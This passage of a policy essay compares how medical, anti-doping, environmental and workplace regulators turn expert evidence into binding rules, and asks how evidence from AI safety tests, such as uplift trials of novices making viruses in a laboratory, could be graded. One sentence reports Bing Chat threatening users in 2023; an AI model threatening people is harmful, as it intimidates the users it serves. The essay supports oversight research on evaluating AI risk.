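Regulators date a recommendation from the last day of the month in which the panel publishes it, according to the health policy organisation KFF, so the official date of issue is later than the real one. The panel took more than 28 months to go from the first draft plan to the final grade, and the first insurers had to comply a year after that. Insurance plans whose year starts in January had until 1 January 2023, almost exactly four years after the process began.

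The panel reopened the question because colorectal cancer had become almost 15% more common among people in their forties between 2000–2002 and 2014–2016. It was still much rarer at that age, with 20 new cases a year per 100,000 people, compared with about 48 among people in their fifties.

No trial had shown that screening people aged 45 to 49 saves lives. The sigmoidoscopy trials excluded them, and three older trials of stool tests included some people under 50 but did not report results for them separately. The panel had good evidence that screening works at 50 and above, and it used three computer models to estimate the effect of starting earlier. On average, the models predicted that starting at 45 instead of 50 would prevent two or three more cancers and one more death per 1,000 people screened. They also predicted a total gain of 22 to 27 years of life among those 1,000 people, or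 eight to ten days per person.

These gains are small compared with those of the whole programme, which prevents 24 to 28 deaths per 1,000 people in the models. They also rest on two favourable assumptions. The panel relied on the versions of the models in which the recent rise in risk continued throughout people's lives, and the models assumed that everyone took every test. In 2016, about a quarter of eligible adults had never been screened. Screening from age 45 to 75 would also cause an estimated 10 to 16 complications per 1,000 people, mainly from colonoscopies, which can cause bleeding or tear the bowel.

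The panel concluded with moderate certainty that the net benefit was moderate. That seems defensible, since a bowel at 47 probably doesn't differ much from one at 50. But the panel lists the effectiveness of screening under 50 as a research gap. A somewhat stricter reading of "moderate", for either certainty or benefit, would have produced a grade of C or I, with no duty to pay.

In the public comments, some people wanted screening to start even earlier, while others opposed any change. Medicom's *Begin colorectal cancer screening at 45 years, not 50, says USPSTF* quotes a Dr Helsingen, who argued in response to the draft that strong recommendations either way are inappropriate, because everyone who is screened bears some burden, only a few benefit, and people weigh the two differently. This is the same objection as in the prostate case, but here the panel chose the grade that binds insurers.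 It replied to its critics that trials, models and trends in the disease together gave adequate evidence of a moderate benefit.

The American Cancer Society recommended 45 as the starting age in 2018, three years before the Task Force did. It could act sooner partly because it labeled its advice "qualified", which is similar to a conditional recommendation under GRADE. The Task Force has no such label, and insurers would have the same duty whatever caveats came with a B grade.

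The panel also had very little evidence about Black Americans, who have the country's highest rates of colorectal cancer and of death from it. It found no study of screening's effectiveness that reported results by race. Another group of specialists had recommended in 2017 that Black adults start at 45 and most others at 50. The Task Force declined to make a separate recommendation, and its models did not support different schedules by race. Lowering the age for everyone made the disagreement less important, but the question of separate recommendations remains for prostate cancer. Black men have about a 5% lifetime chance of dying of it, compared with 3% for white men, but the trials included too few Black men to justify a separate grade.

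Barry and colleagues reply that the panel is developing rules for using observational studies and models where trials left people out. They cite its 2021 recommendation on lung cancer screening, which lowered the starting age from 55 to 50 and reduced the amount of past smoking required. Models predicted that this would increase the number of eligible white adults by 78% and of eligible Black adults by 107%. The approach widens access, but it relies more on modelling for the groups the panel knows least about.

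A small addition to the panel's advice led to a new legal duty for insurers, although no grade changed. Several commenters asked the panel to treat a colonoscopy that follows an abnormal stool test as part of the screening. Insurers could otherwise treat it as a separate diagnostic procedure and charge for it. The panel added to the practical advice that accompanies the grade, explaining that screening brings its full benefit only if the follow-up takes place. In January 2022 three federal departments quoted that advice and concluded that insurers must cover the follow-up colonoscopy free of charge. OPM, the agency that manages health plans for federal employees, told those plans to comply from 2023. The panel's members had probably thought of the passage as guidance for doctors.

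### Two other links between advice and duty

In England, the link between recommendation and duty is tighter. Committees at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraise new medicines for the National Health Service (NHS). When a committee recommends a drug, the NHS must normally make funding available within three months of the final guidance, or within 30 days for some drugs. The duty applies only if a doctor considers the drug right for the patient, and the NHS can ask for more time when the total cost would be very high.

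Unlike the Task Force, NICE makes cost central to its decisions. It estimates how much the NHS would pay for each additional year of life in good health. For many years it generally accepted drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per year gained. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise that range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a medicines deal with the United States. Because the threshold is published, ministers can change it and voters can debate it, while the committee applies it to the evidence on each drug. The Task Force has no comparable figure separating a small benefit from a moderate one.

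The link between expert advice and binding decisions is much looser at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency convenes committees of outside experts to discuss difficult decisions on drugs, and they usually vote in public, but it can decide otherwise. Daval, Kesselheim and colleagues studied votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's decision matched the vote 88% of the time. It approved 97% of the drugs and new uses that its advisers favoured, but withheld approval after only 67% of negative votes. An earlier study of the years 2008 to 2015, by Audrey Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, found that the FDA disagreed with its advisers 22% of the time, and that it was usually stricter than they were when it did. The two studies leave it unclear whether the agency tends to be stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

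The best-known disagreement was over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether one successful trial, alongside another that had failed, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency approved the drug the following June because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the FDA considered reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had not asked the committee whether to accept this intermediate outcome as proof. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

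## How could evidence about AI safety tests be graded?

In medicine, GRADE ranks randomised trials above most other evidence, but a panel that decided which tests AI developers must run would have few such trials. Most of its evidence would be of five kinds, several of which have no obvious place in GRADE's ranking.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How well a model handles fixed tasks, compared with experts or other models | Whether a person could act on the answers |
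| Uplift trial, which compares people with and without a model | How much the model changes what a group of people achieves | What a more skilled group, or a newer model, could achieve |
| Expert attack exercise (red-teaming) | That a particular harmful result is possible | That no other harmful result is possible |
| Safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Which claims the developer relies on, and its evidence for each | Whether the developer overlooked a danger |
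| Incident report | That a failure really happened | How common such failures are, or what has yet to go wrong |

Testers can cheaply rerun an existing benchmark on every new model, but it may not measure what its name suggests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general ability. A developer could improve its score on such a test just by releasing a more capable model.

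Uplift trials measure something more useful, but they are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that a large trial in a biology laboratory took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. A leading biology benchmark cost a similar amount, so time is probably the bigger obstacle.

Incident reports describe real events, but the company involved usually decides how much to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem and, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the causes. A record without incidents is also weak evidence, since the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

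A safety case is only as good as the other evidence it cites. A panel would have to grade each piece of evidence separately and then check whether the pieces together support the conclusion.

### What a failed attempt proves

A successful attempt proves that a model has an ability, but a failed one is only as informative as the elicitation behind it.

Suppose a panel thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has some dangerous ability, and that the testers' methods would reveal the ability, if it exists, with probability *s*. If the testers don't find the ability, the probability that the model has it becomes *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*). If *p* is 50% and *s* is 90%, the probability falls to about 9%. If *s* is 30%, it falls only to about 41%, and the panel has learned very little. A report that testers didn't find an ability is therefore hard to grade without some estimate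 of *s*. Testers could get a rough estimate by trying the same methods on a model they already know has the ability.

Elicitation can be weak even when people have plenty of time. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices were evidently not eliciting the models' best performance.

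Whether participants' poor use of a model is a flaw in a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. A panel that wants to know what the model can do should distrust a failure by people who used it badly. If the panel wants to know what novices would achieve with the model today, the test should reflect their lack of skill. Results for novices can go out of date even if the model never changes, because people get better at using it.

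### What makes a test valid

A test is valid if its result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts a standard division of validity into four parts. Construct validity is whether the test measures the right thing. Internal validity is whether access to the model caused the difference between the trial groups. External validity is whether the finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data are strong enough to support the claim.

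Strength in one part can't make up for weakness in another. A developer could get a very precise score by running the 300-question virology quiz from the invented law a thousand times, but the quiz would still not measure whether a novice can make a virus.

The guidelines also include a simple check for overclaiming. A sound finding should fit in a sentence that states the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the comparison group and the period. For example, "Models don't help novices make viruses" omits nearly all of these details.

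### GRADE's five reasons, applied to AI

The first reason for marking down evidence is risk of bias. This is a serious problem because developers run most tests and often choose the prompts, how much effort to put in and when to stop.

Bias can also come from the marking. Many evaluations use a second AI model to judge the answers, which can be unreliable. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of systems that write doctors' notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The paper also gives a hypothetical example in which a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones. A panel would need to know how many unsafe answers the judge missed, because the overall rate of agreement can hide them. If a developer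 uses a judge's scores to choose between versions of a model, it also needs separate evidence that the chosen version is safe.

If a panel marked down every test that a developer ran, most of its evidence would get the same poor grade, and careful companies would look no better than careless ones. It could distinguish them by how much outsiders can check. The *Principles and Guidelines* set out four levels:

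1. The researchers disclose what they did.
2. They share the data and materials.
3. An independent party verifies that the disclosure is true and complete.
4. Others repeat the work, by rerunning the analysis, trying a different one or collecting new data.

The last level matters because a pass mark such as "no more than three times as accurate" depends on a study's numbers, which can change when the data are reanalysed. In a large project in the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numbers.

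The second reason is unexplained inconsistency between studies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the evidence on uplift as mixed, because novices with models did far better in the study by Zhang and colleagues but not significantly better in a laboratory trial. Its explanation is that models may help more with analysis on a computer than with physical work. This is plausible, and a panel could reasonably treat the two studies as answers to different questions. But AI studies differ in so many ways (models, prompts, tasks, participants) that somebody can always find an explanation afterwards, so an explanation deserves more trust if the researchers predicted the difference.

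The third reason, indirectness, fits AI worst. A drug tested in 2025 is the same molecule in 2026, but an AI product can change before its trial ends. During the laboratory trial, participants got a new OpenAI model on day 28 and a new Anthropic model on day 35. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the version at the start, but people may have stopped using that version by the time the results are published. A strict reading of GRADE would lower the grade of almost every finished trial for this reason. A panel would need a cheap way to connect old results to new models, such as rerunning the parts of a trial that need no human participants.

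The fourth reason to lower a grade under GRADE is imprecision. Reviewers look at the range of plausible values around an average effect, which suits a screening programme that covers millions of people. With a weapon that could kill many people, the most successful novice matters more than the average one, and a trial with 153 participants provides almost no information about what one person in a thousand could do. Reviewers using GRADE would also rate a demonstration by a single expert very low, although one demonstration can settle whether something is possible. So a panel should probably grade evidence that a danger exists separately from evidence that it doesn't.

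The fifth reason is publication bias, and AI companies have a legal motive to withhold findings. Casper and colleagues quote advice to companies that an engineer's written warning about a design could later help the other side in a lawsuit. Safety can also justify secrecy, because a study showing how a model helps people make a virus might itself help people make one. An advisory board considered the ethical risks before authorising publication of the laboratory trial. The studies missing from the public record may therefore be the most alarming. A panel could reduce this bias by having developers register each test before it starts and file the results confidentially.

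### Grading a trial of novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues published the largest laboratory trial of its kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Half used only the internet, and half also used the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials.

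The main outcome was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of about 40% and 19%. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result.

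The other results were a little more favourable to the models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Participants with models became less convinced over time that the models helped, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

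A panel would start the estimate of 1.4 at a grade of high because it comes from a randomised trial. The risk of bias seems low. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. Four people in the internet group admitted to some use of AI, but excluding them changed no conclusion. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers consulted it, but it had no authority over the design. However, the researchers lowered the threshold for producing a virus after the work was over, though before anyone knew which group had done better.

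The obvious weakness is imprecision. The interval includes both a moderate hindrance and a more than twofold improvement, so the evidence should be rated down at least one level. For the main outcome, where the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, rating it down two levels would be fair. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

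| Reason for marking down | The mid-2025 models | Models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | None | None |
| Inconsistency | None | None |
| Indirectness | None, for these tasks | Two levels |
| Imprecision | One level | One level |
| Publication bias | None | None |
| Grade for the effect on a typical task | Moderate | Very low |
| Grade for the main outcome | Low | Very low |

These grades apply to the laboratory tasks. For the question of whether a novice could make a dangerous virus, the evidence on the mid-2025 models would drop another level for indirectness, because the participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or carry out one project from start to finish. Those omissions probably made success easier than it would be in reality. But a real attacker might have more time, and more skill at using models, than a student with four hours of training. Hong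 and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The strongest reason to give the trial a lower grade as evidence for late 2026 comes from its own transcripts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments, a purely computational step. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right fragments, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA, which suggested that participants lacked manual skill.

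According to the laboratory notebooks, many participants had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and the 12 successes are a rate of 41% among them, instead of 21%. Some of the others might have failed even with the right fragments and method. But the mid-2025 models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and would cope better with badly written questions.

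This suggests that the old estimate is too low for newer models, though only another trial could show that they produce more uplift in the laboratory. A grade of "very low" alone would leave this out, so an AI panel should also state whether it expects the estimate to be too high or too low.

The grade also depends on the pass mark. If the developer had to prove that uplift was less than three, as in the stricter version of the invented law, the mid-2025 models would pass on the laboratory tasks because the whole interval is below three. Similar models would fail on the computer-based tasks, so the result would depend mainly on which test was chosen.

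### The grading schemes so far

No scheme yet grades the evidence from AI tests as GRADE does in medicine, though several cover part of the task. STREAM (2025) is a standard for reporting benchmark tests, initially for chemical and biological threats. STREAM excludes trials with human participants, according to the *Principles and Guidelines*. RAND, an American research institute, has published preliminary advice on designing, running and documenting evaluations.

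*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closest to publishing grades for this evidence. It scores developers' safety frameworks against fixed criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. But it grades what companies promise to do, so a developer with an excellent plan could score well even if its tests were poor.

The *Principles and Guidelines* contain 33 recommendations, which reviewers can use as a checklist, though nobody has yet shown that following them improves research. One recommendation would be awkward for a safety panel because it requires a p-value below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for a new claim that AI has an effect. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if AI made no difference.) Among the participants in the laboratory trial who attended almost every session, the group with models was better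 at growing cells, with a p-value of 0.025, which meets the usual threshold but not the stricter one.

A strict threshold for evidence makes sense when the main danger is a false discovery, but in a test of whether an AI helps people make a virus, it makes a real danger easier to miss.

### How much evidence should come before a rule?

Researchers and politicians disagree about how much evidence AI regulation should require. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and insisted that the state's approach rest on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that evidence for the risks behind any highly committal policy should meet a high standard. They wanted research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The argument for a high standard is that a rule based on a mistaken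 fear has real downsides and may draw attention away from better-documented harms.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high bar for evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and they fund or employ many of the researchers. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. This history shows that people can abuse the call for more research, but not whether the evidence on a particular AI risk is good enough.

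The paper's distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, as a ban on an ingredient does with food, while process rules govern how they go about it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. The paper argues that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information. It lists 15 process rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

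One objection to process rules is their cost. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already voluntarily promised to do many of the things the rules would require. Another objection is that the information these rules produce could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues agree that this could happen, but only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Several members of Bommasani's group have since recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith. They also favour agreeing in advance on which evidence should lead to which response, a plan people can accept even if they disagree about how likely a danger is.

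Forecasts could help in drafting a pass mark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that estimates of biological risk converged once forecasters had seen the laboratory trial's results and each other's predictions. The forecasters expected that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. These forecasts are only opinion, but they connect a test result to the harm the test is about, which a pass mark must also do.

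A panel could usefully distinguish process rules from substantive ones. A rule requiring developers to run a test is mostly about process, so moderate or even low certainty that the test is informative could be enough. A rule blocking models that fail the test is substantive and needs better evidence. The distinction is less clear when the test takes a year, because a developer that can't release its model until the test ends is in effect under a ban.

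### What should an insufficient-evidence finding trigger?

In medical screening, doctors usually leave a healthy patient alone when the evidence is found insufficient. An AI developer, by contrast, releases the model unless someone intervenes. If a finding of insufficient evidence had no consequences, a developer could benefit from testing badly or not at all.

Blocking every model until the evidence was sufficient would be too strict. New models would rarely have a completed trial of their own, so the panel would block nearly all of them, including many that posed no unusual danger.

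It seems better for the finding to trigger a duty to produce the missing evidence by a deadline, along with temporary safeguards. For the biology example, a panel might first order a rerun of the computational steps on current models, which should take weeks at most. If the models now gave good advice, a new laboratory trial would follow, and developers would have to keep their biological filters on in the meantime. METR suggests that AI companies could pool money for such trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them. The temporary safeguards should expire unless the panel renews them with reasons, so that they don't stay in force just because the panel is slow.

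Experts will often disagree about whether evidence is insufficient or just weak. The principles for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an international review of the science, allow the text to note dissenting views. This seems better for AI than the US health panel's ban on minority reports, because a regulator choosing temporary safeguards would want to know whether a third of the panel believed the danger was already real.

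Safeguards should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that in medicine the evidence required for a change to an AI system should increase with the plausible harm, the number of patients affected, and the difficulty of reversing the change. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it within hours of learning of a problem, but it can't take back copies that people have downloaded. A panel would therefore have the strongest case for requiring evidence before a developer makes a model available for download.

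## Do expert bodies move faster than legislatures?

Some expert bodies move much faster than legislatures, but others take longer to revise one rule than a parliament takes to pass a law. The World Health Organization recommends strains for influenza vaccines twice a year. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration took almost eight years, on average, to issue a standard. Supporters of a panel for AI tests usually have something like the influenza process in mind, but a new panel would not necessarily work that quickly.

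### Influenza strains, twice a year

Influenza viruses change constantly, so last winter's vaccine may be a poor match for this winter's viruses. National laboratories collect samples throughout the year. They send representative samples to one of seven WHO collaborating centres, according to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The centres study each virus's genes and its antigenic properties, which affect whether the immune system will recognise it. They also develop the seed viruses that vaccine makers need.

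The WHO calls together experts from these centres, regulatory laboratories, national laboratories and universities twice a year, once for each hemisphere's winter. Its latest northern advice, *Recommendations for influenza vaccine composition for the 2026-2027 northern hemisphere season* (2026), came out on 27 February after a four-day consultation. The consultation for the southern hemisphere, described in *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition for the 2026 southern hemisphere*, also took four days.

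Laboratories then make versions of the chosen viruses that grow well enough for mass production. According to GISAID's *Human Influenza Vaccine Composition*, the collaborating centres check the properties of these versions before releasing them to any institution that asks. The WHO's choice is not binding, but national regulators and vaccine companies around the world use it.

The experts can finish in four days because the evidence is already available when they arrive and they have very little to decide. They choose which viruses should go into the next vaccine, and don't debate whether people should get vaccinated or how much proof a vaccine needs.

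The process is weakest after the experts choose the strains, because manufacturers need about six months to produce the vaccine and the virus can change in the meantime. In 2014, the experts met on schedule in February, but a new variant of one strain began to spread shortly afterwards. That winter's American vaccine did not match the new variant, and it cut the risk of influenza serious enough for a doctor's visit by only about 19%.

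### The anti-doping list, once a year

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) revises its list of banned substances and methods every year. Unlike the WHO's advice, the list is binding on every sports body that has signed the World Anti-Doping Code. World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List* sets out the calendar:

1. In January, a group of expert advisers holds its first meeting. It gathers new research and intelligence from police and drug companies.
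2. WADA circulates a draft list to sports bodies and others, and the advisers revise it in response to their comments.
3. A health and medical committee reviews the draft and makes recommendations.
4. WADA's executive committee approves the list in September.
5. WADA publishes it by 1 October, and it takes effect on 1 January.

WADA can ban a substance that meets two of three criteria: it enhances or could enhance performance, it poses an actual or potential health risk, or it violates the "spirit of sport". This is a low evidence standard, since potential effects are enough. Two other rules make it easier to act on limited evidence. Athletes with a medical need can apply for an exemption, which reduces the harm from a mistaken ban, and under the Code, an athlete accused of doping can't contest the decision to put the substance on the list.

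The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) seems to update its Prohibited List on a reliable schedule. Nemzeti Sport's *A WADA közzétette a 2027-es tiltólistát* (2026) reported the publication of the 2027 list in September 2026, and bbc.bm's *2027 WADA Prohibited List to take effect on January 1st* confirms the usual starting date.

Even so, a yearly list can take well over a year to deal with a new practice. During the 2024 Tour de France, a cycling website reported that three teams might be using carbon monoxide inhalation. Repeated inhalation may stimulate the body to make red blood cells. According to TASS's *Без угарного газа и пиявок. Вступил в силу новый запрещенный список WADA* (2026), cycling's federation banned the practice outside medical facilities in February 2025, while WADA's ban took effect on 1 January 2026, about a year and a half after the report. If a practice comes to light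 just after a September meeting, WADA's normal calendar delays any ban by more than 15 months.

WADA must also publish its list on schedule, but it can put off deciding about a particular drug. In 2024 it began monitoring semaglutide, the weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, which means it looks for patterns of misuse without banning the drug. Semaglutide is still not on the list for 2027, and Al Bayan's *أدوية إنقاص الوزن خارج قائمة حظر المنشطات في 2027* gives January 2028 as the earliest date for a ban under the usual timetable.

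WADA's head of science, Olivier Rabin, says the agency needs more time because it doesn't know whether the drugs' effects in people with obesity also occur in highly trained athletes. Athletes might lose muscle along with fat, which would make many of them perform worse. That is a reasonable scientific answer, but WADA's criteria would allow a ban on grounds of health and the spirit of sport alone, and in a recent survey of more than 100 sports doctors, 12% knew of athletes taking such drugs without a medical need. The delay is therefore partly a choice, and a panel on AI tests could also choose to wait, year after year.

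### Five-year reviews that take longer

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on six common air pollutants every five years, with advice from a standing committee of scientists. The agency usually misses the deadline. Going by its decision dates, it completed ten reviews of its health limits for ozone and particles between 1993 and 2024. Only two came within five years of the previous one. These were the ozone review in 1997 and the particle review in 2024, when the agency reopened its 2020 decision. The other intervals ranged from just over five years to 14 years. The limit for lead, set in 1978, stayed the same for 30 years.

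The deadline still has some effect, because people can sue the agency for missing it. A lawsuit forced the review of lead that cut the limit by 90% in 2008. Courts therefore often schedule late reviews, which they could not do without a statutory deadline to enforce.

The US Preventive Services Task Force is similarly required by statute to review and update its recommendations at least once every five years. It published recommendations on colorectal cancer in 2008, 2016 and 2021, on breast cancer in 2009, 2016 and 2024, and on lung cancer in 2013 and 2021. Only one of those five intervals was about five years, and the others were seven or eight.

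The Task Force has regular opportunities to notice that a recommendation is old. According to the Congressional Research Service, it considers topic nominations every month and draws up a priority list every year. But each update goes through the full procedure, and the 16 volunteers can handle only a limited number at once.

### Eight years for a workplace standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets rules for American workplaces, and no law requires it to revise them on a schedule. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. It found that they took an average of seven years and nine months. The slowest, on scaffolding for construction workers, took 19 years. The average probably understates how long OSHA takes,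 because it includes only finished standards. OSHA had been working on a rule for silica dust since 1997 and still had not issued it when the report was published.

Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that OSHA took about 50% longer than the EPA to approve new rules and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. So OSHA was unusually slow, even for an American agency.

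Officials and experts gave the auditors three main reasons for the delays. Since 1980, Congress and successive presidents have added procedural steps, such as consultations with small businesses that take about eight months. Political appointees serve for about three years and tend to bring new priorities. Courts also examine OSHA's evidence more closely than most agencies' evidence. To survive a challenge, OSHA must show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that every affected industry can afford and carry out the remedy. It often gets that information by visiting workplaces, for which it usually needs the employer's permission.

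Deadlines helped. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average. The remaining 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Part of the difference may come from other help, since Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures.

OSHA once tried to move fast in setting limits on chemicals in workplace air. It had adopted about 425 of these limits in 1971, mostly from existing rules for government contractors. By 1988 it had issued only 24 standards for specific substances through its normal procedure. The agency said at this pace it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use and would never keep up with new ones.

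Meanwhile, the ACGIH, a private body of industrial hygienists, had kept recommending new exposure limits. In June 1988 OSHA proposed new or stricter limits for more than 400 substances, choosing those for which the ACGIH's recommendations went further than the law. Seven months later it issued a standard covering 428 substances, which lowered 212 existing limits and added 164 new ones. The whole process took 15 months, less time than any of the other 57 standards the auditors examined.

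Companies sued, complaining that OSHA had lumped too many substances together and allowed too little time for comment. Unions also sued because they thought many of the limits were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the whole standard. The ruling, in Justia's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, allows one rulemaking to cover many substances, but only if the evidence supports each limit on its own, which OSHA's evidence did not. OSHA revoked the new limits in *Air Contaminants* (1993), and the older ones came back into force.

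This case should worry anyone who designs a panel for AI tests. The expert body had done its work and the agency was willing to follow it, but the update failed because the law required a separate, expensive proof for each number. Labor officials told the auditors that the ruling discouraged them from combining standards again.

OSHA also has an emergency power, which lets it issue a temporary standard immediately if workers face "grave danger". It used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down all or part of five of the standards. In the last case, on asbestos, OSHA estimated that six months of stricter limits would prevent at least 80 deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain. OSHA issued no further emergency standards in the period the auditors covered. The mine safety agency, which has a very similar power, issued five emergency standards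 from 1987 onwards, and nobody challenged them in court. It can probably show danger much more easily because it regulates a single industry and its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year.

### How soon evidence goes out of date

The harm a slow review does depends on how quickly the evidence changes. In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews of medical treatments, looking for later evidence that would change their conclusions in an important way. Half of the reviews lasted at least five and a half years, but 23% were out of date within two years, 15% within one, and 7% before they were published.

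A five-year cycle therefore works fairly well for the typical medical question but badly for a large minority. A panel could save a lot of effort by reviewing some questions more often than others, if it could predict which ones would change.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, some medical panels replaced periodic updates with living guidelines, in which researchers search continuously for new studies and the panel revises individual recommendations as soon as the evidence justifies it. An Australian group published weekly updates for much of the pandemic. In October 2020, a large international trial reported that the antiviral remdesivir did little or nothing for hospital patients, and the WHO's panel advised against the drug five weeks later. The panel reversed its advice in 2022 after further trials suggested that the drug helped.

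For comparison, the Task Force needed more than 28 months to lower the starting age for colorectal screening. Much of the gap comes from the living guideline's circumstances. Large trials were producing results unusually fast, governments paid for the extra work, and doctors urgently needed advice. A living guideline also can't go faster than its evidence, so if a question needs a year-long trial, weekly searches won't answer it sooner.

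The guidelines were also only advice, so the panels could revise them without forcing anyone to rewrite a contract. AI developers would struggle to prepare for a binding test that changed every week. A panel could get some of the benefit of frequent updates by continuously updating its published assessment of each test and changing the legal requirement on fixed dates.

### How long legislatures take

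The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in May 2024, 37 months later. ChatGPT appeared during this process, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The duty to evaluate the most capable models began in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

California was much quicker. A state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. Counting from January is somewhat generous, because SB 53 built on the vetoed SB 1047, which was introduced about 20 months before the signing.

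| Decision | From start to decision | From decision to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza strains | Monitoring all year, then four days | About six months, for production |
| Anti-doping list | Eight months | Less than four months |
| Colorectal screening from age 45 | More than 28 months | At least a year |
| Average US workplace standard, 1981–2010 | 93 months | Varies; about four years for full compliance with the 1989 chemical limits |
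| EU AI Act | 37 months | 14 months, for the duty to evaluate models |
| California's SB 53 | Under nine months | Three months |

On these figures, a determined legislature is much faster than a slow expert body. But the table leaves out bills that never passed, and most bills in most legislatures fail. It also compares legislatures' new laws with expert bodies' revisions, and legislatures are worse at revising. Congress amended the law behind the 1975 fuel-economy test three times without replacing the test. Nothing obliges a legislature to return to a subject, whereas even the EPA must eventually review its air limits.

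### When the legislature overtook the standards bodies

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act because its experts were late. The amendment concerned high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. These are a separate category from general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems in areas such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committees work by consensus among experts from many countries and companies, and they were trying to agree on methods for which industry had little established practice.

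Most of the duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to follow the law's general wording and work out for themselves how to prove compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until a set time after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, but no later than one of two final dates.

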